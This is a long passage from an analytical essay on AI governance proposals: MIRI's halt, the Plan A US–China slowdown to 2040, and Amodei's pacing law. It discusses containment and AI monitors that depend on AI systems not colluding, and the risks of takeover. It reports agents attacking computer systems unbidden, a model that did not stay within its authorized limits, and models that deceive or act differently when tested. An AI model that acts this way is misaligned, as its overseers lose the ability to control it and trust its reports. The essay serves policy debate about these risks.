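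Amodei denies that he wants AI to govern. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in full, he calls the idea "terrible" and distinguishes it from letting AI complete tasks such as designing a drug. He would also limit how far AI systems can build their own successors. Mowshowitz accepts that this has long been Amodei's public position but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but Ball's company cedes control one task at a time, and the people in charge may not notice when their approval has become a formality.

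Others would welcome a handover. Forethought published a piece that argues for giving power to AI systems that reflect carefully on moral questions, on the grounds that they would be less likely than people to commit terrible moral errors. The piece answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that the default future would disenfranchise far more beings, since digital minds might have no rights at all. But humanity would have lost self-government even if those systems ruled well.

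Mowshowitz reaches his conclusion by elimination, so one good plan would refute it, and he asks readers to produce one. His argument therefore supports waiting for such a plan better than it supports never building superintelligence. One objection to a halt is that an agreement strong enough to stop every company from building superintelligence might also be strong enough to make them keep people in charge of it. The best reply is that a halt is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to tell whether an official understood a decision or merely approved it.

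### No will, no end date and lost benefits

MIRI's team admits that governments lack the consensus and political will for a halt. Support is easier to find outside government. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describes a petition to stop the development of superintelligence, signed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, among others. Signatories need not agree on the size of the risk, which Hinton himself has put at 10% on one occasion and above 50% on another, according to *The Problem*. By November 2026, opponents were also organising a protest at Anthropic and suing AI companies to make them stop.

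Weak support today doesn't show that a halt would be wrong, and Kokotajlo defends his proposed slowdown in the same way. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises the same objection to building AGI, which no electorate ever chose, and argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether people want it at all.

Some critics reject a halt because they don't expect superintelligence any time soon. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers this in some ways the best objection to slowing down. If the critics are right, a halt would sacrifice useful progress to prevent a distant danger. Building an off switch without using it would sacrifice much less. A cap set well above current models would also do little harm if progress stalled, because few developers would reach it.

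The lack of an agreed end is a more serious weakness. MIRI's team would lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. The team admits that researchers don't have even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence, and says the halt should last as long as necessary, even centuries. This loose standard would make it easy for officials to keep postponing the end, as Bostrom fears, while companies and treasuries would press them to declare early that it had been met.

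Aguirre suggests a more precise standard, under which developers of any autonomous system would have to estimate the probability of a dangerous failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. He hopes that some properties, such as whether people can always switch a system off, can be proved mathematically. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but a modern AI model is vastly more complicated. Governments could at least end the halt gradually, by permitting more kinds of AI as researchers came to understand them, or by allowing one closely supervised international project to continue.

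Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost" but expects the loss to be smaller than people assume. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so some of the most valuable scientific tools would fall far below his caps. He also argues that if humanity waits until advanced AI is safe, almost everyone will still receive its benefits. That is fair for a halt of a few years. But over twenty years, about one in seven people now alive would die at present death rates, and better tools would save only some of them, so Bostrom's objection to waiting applies.

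### Technologies that people held back

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives two precedents for restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing biological weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Bans on human cloning are another example. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. This is the closest precedent for a pause that ends when people know how to proceed safely, although it was far shorter than the halt MIRI has in mind.

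The precedents show that societies can refuse a technology, but MIRI's team acknowledges that the restrained technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful to businesses and armies well before its development has to stop. AI chips also have many harmless uses, so violations would be harder to recognise. The biological weapons ban had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

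The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because manufacturers could switch to substitutes. Tool AI could be such a substitute if it gave companies and governments most of what they hoped to get from AGI, but a better medical program would not satisfy an army that wanted superintelligence to dominate its rivals. Aguirre observes that the great powers have no armies of cloned soldiers because they chose not to build them, and that attempts to prevent a great power from developing something it badly wants have a poor record. He therefore thinks a lasting agreement has to begin with the United States and China each deciding, for its own reasons, that it doesn't want superintelligence.

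## The case for a negotiated slowdown until 2040

A halt would last until somebody found a safe way to continue, and nobody knows how long that would take. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a third course, in which the United States and China keep developing AI under joint supervision, slowly enough for safety research to keep up. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, it recommends a plan to governments and then tries to predict, year by year from 2027 to 2040, what would happen if they carried it out.

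### The plan and its rivals

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president must choose a policy in 2029. If nobody intervenes, superintelligence arrives in about 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists the president's options with the authors' estimates. The two middle columns below show how one author, Eli Lifland, expects each plan to turn out if the United States attempts it from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five authors give for each plan happening.

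| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China that each side can check | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | Attacks China's AI projects to gain time for safety work | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by at least two months | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
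| C: burn the lead | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Continues at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | Seeks a worldwide stop for at least a few years | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The odds for Plan A are slightly lower than the 5 to 20% in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, but that range also covers similar deals. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely.

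Plan A is unlikely, but it can still be worth a lot of effort. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall chance of a takeover by almost five points, mainly because Plan A allows more time. He expects about six years between AI that can do all programming and AI that could seize control, compared with about one year in a race. Safety researchers would get the equivalent of a million years of work instead of 200.

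In Plans B and C, the United States also tries to negotiate, but it won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and China won't sign a deal it can't check. In Plan B, the conflict then escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to risk war.

Plan S resembles the halt that MIRI wants, although existing models would keep running. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, because it is simpler and officials who don't understand AI would be less likely to get it wrong. But they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, and safety researchers would have learned less by then because they would have had no new models to study. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is.

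### From counting chips to superintelligence

Plan A has to work between governments that distrust each other, so each must be safe even if the other tries to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though the team doesn't officially endorse his account. He thinks China has good reason to accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

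The governments begin by controlling sales of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. Each government orders its companies to sell only to licensed customers and lets the other side's auditors check the sales.

Next, they find the chips that companies already own. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. Big buyers declare their purchases first, and analysts check these declarations against the suppliers'. Satellite images reveal some of the missing chips, and the governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. Alexander says the team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario, each side is confident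 after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Even 1% would be equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, because the scenario treats the equivalent of 2,800 as 0.001% of the world's computing power.

The known chips would then go into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, so all new training would stop during the first year while companies keep running their existing models. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later versions would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Data centres that serve customers would keep their work private, while those that train models would publish their activity, including the methods they used to shape each model's values.

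Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. They try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because officials can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Because research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling. Because they don't assume that these systems are trustworthy, the systems run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves. AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. The ceiling stays fixed because, as Alexander accepts, none of these measures would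 contain a superintelligence.

The expert-level systems spend the next five years mostly on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. If they fail, the stop can continue.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to the plan doubts that this stage could last, because he thinks a million minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political control. A member of the plan's team replied that legal research would be closely regulated and that a secret project would have too few chips. This reply addresses the fear that somebody would build a superintelligence in secret, but it does less to address the fear that the expert-level systems would outwit their guards. To prevent that,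 the plan depends on AI systems from different companies not conspiring with one another.

In about 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, once researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned. Elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The world moves on to superintelligence only after that, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

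### Why the plan does not go slower

Alexander gives four reasons for not spreading the same steps over fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to break down, so the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. A state that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might gain a decisive advantage from them after somewhat more than a decade. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a few scattered computers might eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. His last reason, which the main text of *AI 2040* leaves out, is that each year of delay lowers the risk from AI but adds a year in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen.

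The team considers the first danger the most likely. The member who replied to Mowshowitz's reader estimated about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of the best human experts by then.

These arguments support a limit of a few decades, but not 2040 in particular. The authors would prefer a slower handover if a deal could last long enough, and Alexander says they would change the pace if the evidence changed. The date is best read as a guess about when waiting becomes more dangerous than going ahead.

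### Growth, and the caps on it

In the scenario, expert-level AI is designing factories and running the robots in them long before 2040. The authors have revised the scenario several times, so its figures vary between accounts. Hamamoto reports that American output grows by about 50% in 2032, while the share of work that machines do, measured by its value, rises from about 20% that year to 85% in 2035. The 80,000 Hours interview puts growth at about 85% by 2032–33, with an agreed limit of one doubling a year. One of the scenario's footnotes has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

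Growth this fast could start a new arms race even if nobody cheated on AI. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start at the same size, then after ten years the ratio between them is

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ = 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

America's economy would be about nine times as large as its rival's, and America could easily overpower it. At ordinary growth rates of 3% and 2%, the gap after the same ten years would be only about 10%. A small difference in how quickly two countries adopted robots could therefore legally give one of them the same dominance that a secret superintelligence project would have.

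The plan deals with this by confining AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor, and by capping how many robots and how much computing power each may produce. Production of both may still quadruple every year. Companies buy permits for their share, and in 2032 a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The United States receives 35% of the world's robots and computing power, China 20%, and everyone else 45%. Most of that 45% goes to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories. As long as every share grows at the same rate, no country can pull further ahead of the others.

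The split would be hard to negotiate. Equal shares per person would give China about four times as much as the United States. Shares based on what each country already had would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead at signing. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. One critic in Mowshowitz's survey thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a deal making American superiority permanent, and a split of 35 to 20 looks much like that. Mowshowitz concedes that if the critic is right, there may be no terms both sides would accept, because even a wise American government would agree to equality only if it got a lot in return. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure to sign them was strong enough, and that the scenario allows some rebalancing of the shares.

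Many economists would consider the caps unnecessary. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who compares growth of 50% in one year to "science fantasy". He would find even 50% over five years extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts who assume rapid AI progress expect growth of around 4% a year by 2050. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 18 years. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would barely change the recommendations, since the reasons for controlling AI development would remain. That is true of the recommendations on chips and the ceiling, but the plan also relies on growth to fund support for displaced workers.

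### Whether governments would behave well enough

Alexander admits that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. He hopes that AI forecasters with good track records will help voters and politicians choose sensible policies. But the forecasters become trustworthy gradually, and they may not be good enough to help by 2029, when the hardest decision comes.

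A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, so they would see no reason to negotiate about both together. The commenter adds that politicians who did accept that superintelligence was near might prefer to take over the AI companies, which would be simpler than a treaty and probably popular. The president would then control the most powerful AI, which is the kind of concentration of power that Plan A tries to prevent.

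Kokotajlo doesn't expect events to follow the plan. He told 80,000 Hours that if the world succeeds, it will be by muddling through, but that people who have already thought about the choices will muddle through better. He has also changed his mind about where to start, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match the rules, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress and would slow down too. This first step is easier because Congress doesn't need China's consent to regulate American companies.

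He cites the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War as a precedent for working with an enemy. Officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing American atomic secrets. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials in similar daily contact, rather than a single treaty that both sides sign and leave to inspectors. The comparison shows that distrust doesn't rule out cooperation, but the wartime allies had a common enemy and their alliance broke up soon after they defeated it.

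Inspectors can count chips and read training records, but they can't tell whether a president will keep the deal during a crisis over Taiwan, or whether a regulator will approve an unsafe model because its maker is a major local employer. Kokotajlo proposes making the outcome depend less on people behaving well. If the training records are public, outsiders can see what values a company has given its models, and executives or officials will find it harder to secretly make the models loyal to themselves. If many companies have similar models, none of them can dominate.

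The proposed penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. Each could then destroy the other's data centres without bombing a nuclear power's territory. A country that left the deal would lose the computing power it had gained under it.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that this would work quickly enough. A country planning to defect could secretly disable the shutdown switches in its chips, disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to guard the data centres. Even a few days' delay could be fatal. The country could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, and banning each country from keeping forces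 near its own data centres abroad.

His worry is serious because the deal lets so much hardware accumulate. By 2034 the world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100 chips, about 200 times what it had when the counting began. That exceeds the hundredfold build-up that Kokotajlo warns could speed up a renewed race. Plan S allows no new training, so there would be less reason to build such a stockpile.

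Other critics fear that the enforcement would be too powerful. In Mowshowitz's survey, the writer Ramez Naam calls the plan authoritarian, though he credits its authors with trying to limit the restrictions. Mowshowitz replies that democracies accepted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic and put up with intrusive tax collection every year without becoming dictatorships. Home computers are a harder case. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that a government would need 5 to 10% of the world's computers for a secret training project and could hardly collect them unnoticed. He acknowledges that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, the plan might require caps on ordinary chips, or a new design that made them useless for training AI. These controls would affect products that ordinary families buy, but they would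 still apply to the manufacturers.

### An off-ramp or a cushioned upheaval

Employment falls steeply in the scenario even if governments behave as hoped. In an interview, Kokotajlo put the share of Americans in paid work at 8% by 2036–37. Hamamoto finds that in the current version of the scenario, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Even in this gentler version, two-thirds of jobs disappear in five years, compared with about a quarter in four years during the Depression.

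The citizens' dividend, funded by fees for robot and computing permits, would prevent most of the kind of poverty that followed the Depression. Alexander puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, while the current version starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. The authors are unsure of these amounts, which also depend on unusual prices. Machines would make most goods and services very cheap but land more expensive, so a millionaire might still struggle to buy a house by the sea. Even so, an American who lost a job would be far richer than before.

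People in other countries would get much less protection. Their dividend would average $1,200 at first and $9,000 later, amounts the paper describes as a concession to political reality rather than as fair. A garment worker in Bangladesh might lose her wages to a robot whose permit fee mostly supports families in Ohio. Cheaper goods would help her, but she would have no vote in the country that decided the size of her payment.

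The dividend also depends on machines increasing output as fast as they replace workers. If growth were only 4% a year, permits might bring in too little to support a population that was mostly out of work. The experts who forecast that rate expect labour force participation to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. If they are right, a huge dividend wouldn't be necessary. The dangerous case lies between the two forecasts, where AI can replace most office workers but can't build houses or grow food more cheaply.

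People would be physically much safer than in a race, but the risk would still be far higher than any government would accept when licensing an aircraft. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Lifland is less optimistic, and his 72% chance of avoiding a takeover implies a 28% chance of one. His estimate averages over good and bad attempts at the plan, which may explain some of the difference.

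Self-government would be at risk well before 2040, because the dividend would create a one-sided dependence on the state, which worries both Kulveit and colleagues and Kokotajlo. Public training records and competition between AI companies would help restrain the companies, but they would do less to restrain the government that paid the dividend. After the handover, voters could still replace their leaders, but no court or legislature could overrule the AI systems on the use of force, and people could no longer switch them all off. Whether these limits on human control were a protection or a loss would depend entirely on whether the alignment work had succeeded.

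Kokotajlo expects existing political factions to fall apart and new ideologies to replace old ones. He thinks society will change more slowly than technology, because people will still think at their usual speed, but that the change will feel very rapid to them. By Makrehchi's absorption test, schools, courts and labour markets would have a few years to adapt to more change than they have previously faced in a century. Plan A is therefore better described as a way to soften the upheaval than as a way to avoid it, at least if its authors are right about growth.

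Most of this upheaval comes from the decision to raise the capability ceiling to the level of the best human experts by 2035. The governments could count the chips and audit the data centres but keep the ceiling much lower. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, the spread of existing models would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did, and institutions absorbed the internet. A deal with a lower ceiling would come closer to an off-ramp, but it would also be much closer to Plan S, so it would last only as long as both governments were willing not to build more capable AI.

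## The case for a slower pace set by companies and law

A deal with China might take years to negotiate, but American AI companies could slow down sooner, by choice or because Congress requires it. Supporters of pacing want AI to keep improving, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. If that can be done without severe disruption, pacing is a third option between racing and stopping, and premise 3 is false.

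### From a petition to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the programmer Willison, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow automated AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

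Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma because none could risk slowing down alone. Under an older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would do the same once they heard about it.

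In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. AI agents at several companies had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, most seriously at Hugging Face. The attacks did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

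Like Bostrom, Amodei thinks researchers could make better use of a slowdown now than in 2023, because today's models can deceive and cheat. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. His priorities for that time, according to NDTV Profit, are tighter day-to-day monitoring and containment, better alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more reliable tests. Companies that agree to slow down together might break competition law, so he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety.

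Amodei also thinks one company's restraint can spread to others through the job market. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doesn't think the benefit justifies the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

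### Five principles for legislation

By his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarizes the five principles he proposed for such a law.

The first is risk assessment. Companies would have to assess a model's dangers before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. This would partly close the gap that lets a company use a dangerous model in private for months. Mowshowitz supports the idea but worries that a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one of its own.

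Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and other dangers to national security. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. The large companies already test their models before release, but a test does little if a company can ignore a bad result.

The third would place independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators could see internal risk assessments and publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but Mowshowitz finds that they haven't fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

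The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is a broader limit on how fast companies may advance frontier AI. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable if its carelessness caused harm.

### What a waiting period would do

Companies have used AI in AI development for years, for example to make their chips' calculations more efficient or to write code that filters data. Amodei considers such uses unremarkable, but he thinks no company should allow full recursive self-improvement, which involves no human and may soon be possible. He uses the waiting period to separate the two.

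After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. During the wait, the company could still use the model for safety and security work, and its researchers could study how the model behaves before it helped build anything. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away.

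A fixed wait between generations of models slows a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation. If all progress stopped during a 90-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to 270 days, or one and a half times as long. If AI researchers later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days, or four times as long. If each model helped build the next, the wait would limit development to about four generations a year, however capable the models became.

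The total delay depends on how many generations separate today's models from dangerous ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes there are six and calculates the delay from the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own. The same method works for the longer waits in Amodei's proposed law.

| Wait after each generation | Time added over six generations, if progress stops during each wait | Time added if progress continues at half speed |
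|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

The middle column is probably too generous, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström also suspects the true number of generations is well below six. With three generations, every figure in the table would halve.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. In the best case, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, but the 14-day wait would gain less than three months. At 14 days per generation, a company would need 26 generations to gain a year. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

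The rule would also be hard to apply in borderline cases. It covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements and claim that none was significant. A company could also pass off capabilities research as exempt safety work, because the two overlap. Evaluators inside the company would have the best chance of noticing either tactic.

### Capability thresholds instead of compute caps

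A law could pace the frontier more broadly by capping the computing power that companies devote to more capable models. It could instead block the training or use of models above a certain level of capability until their developers had made them safe enough. Amodei prefers capability thresholds and would let an agency set them. He thinks companies could get around limits on computing power more easily than tests of how a model behaves. Better algorithms, for example, let companies build more capable models with the same computing power, so Aguirre's caps would need regular tightening. A threshold also gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because the safer they make a model, the sooner they can proceed.

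But regulators would have to infer a model's capability from tests, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers can't be sure how capable a model will be before they train it, so a ban on training would have to rely on forecasts or tests partway through. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

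OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own version of thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

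Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

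Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two plans differ mainly in who enforces them. Amodei wants a regulator that can block a model, while OpenAI relies on standards that laboratories agree among themselves. Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What the companies have done

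OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

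Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that training produces, harder to steal. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security weaknesses. It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

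Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped for six weeks and then worked for six would get about as far as it would have in twelve weeks at its old pace.

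Neither company stopped releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more leading models in November. An Anthropic executive told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

### Is it enough?

Häggström, who also criticized Bostrom's calculation, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposal is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its rivals do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others are doing.

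The best reply is that one company can delay only its own models. If Anthropic waited 90 days after each generation and its rivals didn't, it could lose a lead of a few months after one or two generations, and less cautious companies would then set the pace. Häggström answers that Anthropic should stop and use the decision to alert the public. A stop might prompt governments to act when another essay would not, although the July attack on Hugging Face did not halt AI development.

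Other critics accept a legal wait but want a longer one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's proposals would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. An agency could partly address this criticism by extending the wait, if it had the expertise and political support to resist companies that wanted to proceed.

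Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he would still believe that companies can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief. An extra year or two might be enough if careful engineering can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes, but it would only postpone the danger if nobody learns how to control superintelligence in that time.

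### Rivals and self-interest

Some rivals show little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and late November, and new flagship models from Chinese laboratories nearly every month. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only American companies paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government. Within the United States, a law would work better than promises because it would slow Google and Meta as well as the companies that volunteered.

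A law could also protect the companies that helped write it, because large companies can afford lawyers and audits that a new firm can't. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues, however, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas companies are arguing about AI rules in front of a public that largely distrusts them.

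Anthropic's lobbying is stronger evidence against the company than its motives are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Both provisions contradict the principles Amodei published a month later. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

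Anthropic also had money at stake. It had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation 11 days before the second essay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, concedes that the essay may not explain the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Its better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have started training in November without its safety concerns. Evaluators with full access could, so the limits on their access damage Amodei's case more than the share price does.

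### What pacing leaves untouched

A slower pace would mainly affect models that don't exist yet. Nobody can take back open models that people have already downloaded, so criminals could use them as easily during a slowdown as before it. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open models. A slowdown would give hospitals and power companies more time before stronger models arrived, but only their own preparations would protect them against the models already in circulation.

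The waiting rule wouldn't stop businesses from replacing workers either. It limits what a new model may do inside an AI company's research programme, so a company could sell the model to employers while its own researchers waited to use it. An accountant already replaced by a 2026 model would gain nothing from a 90-day delay in building the next one. Even 18 months is short compared with the decade or more that governments took to respond to social media. Pacing could therefore reduce the risk of people losing control of AI but do little about gradual disempowerment.

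## How these futures are forecast, and how good the forecasts are

An 18-month delay would be very valuable if AI that can do its own research is two years away, but much less so if it is twenty years away. Other arguments depend on timing too. Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on gradual adjustment only if change takes decades, while Plan A assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

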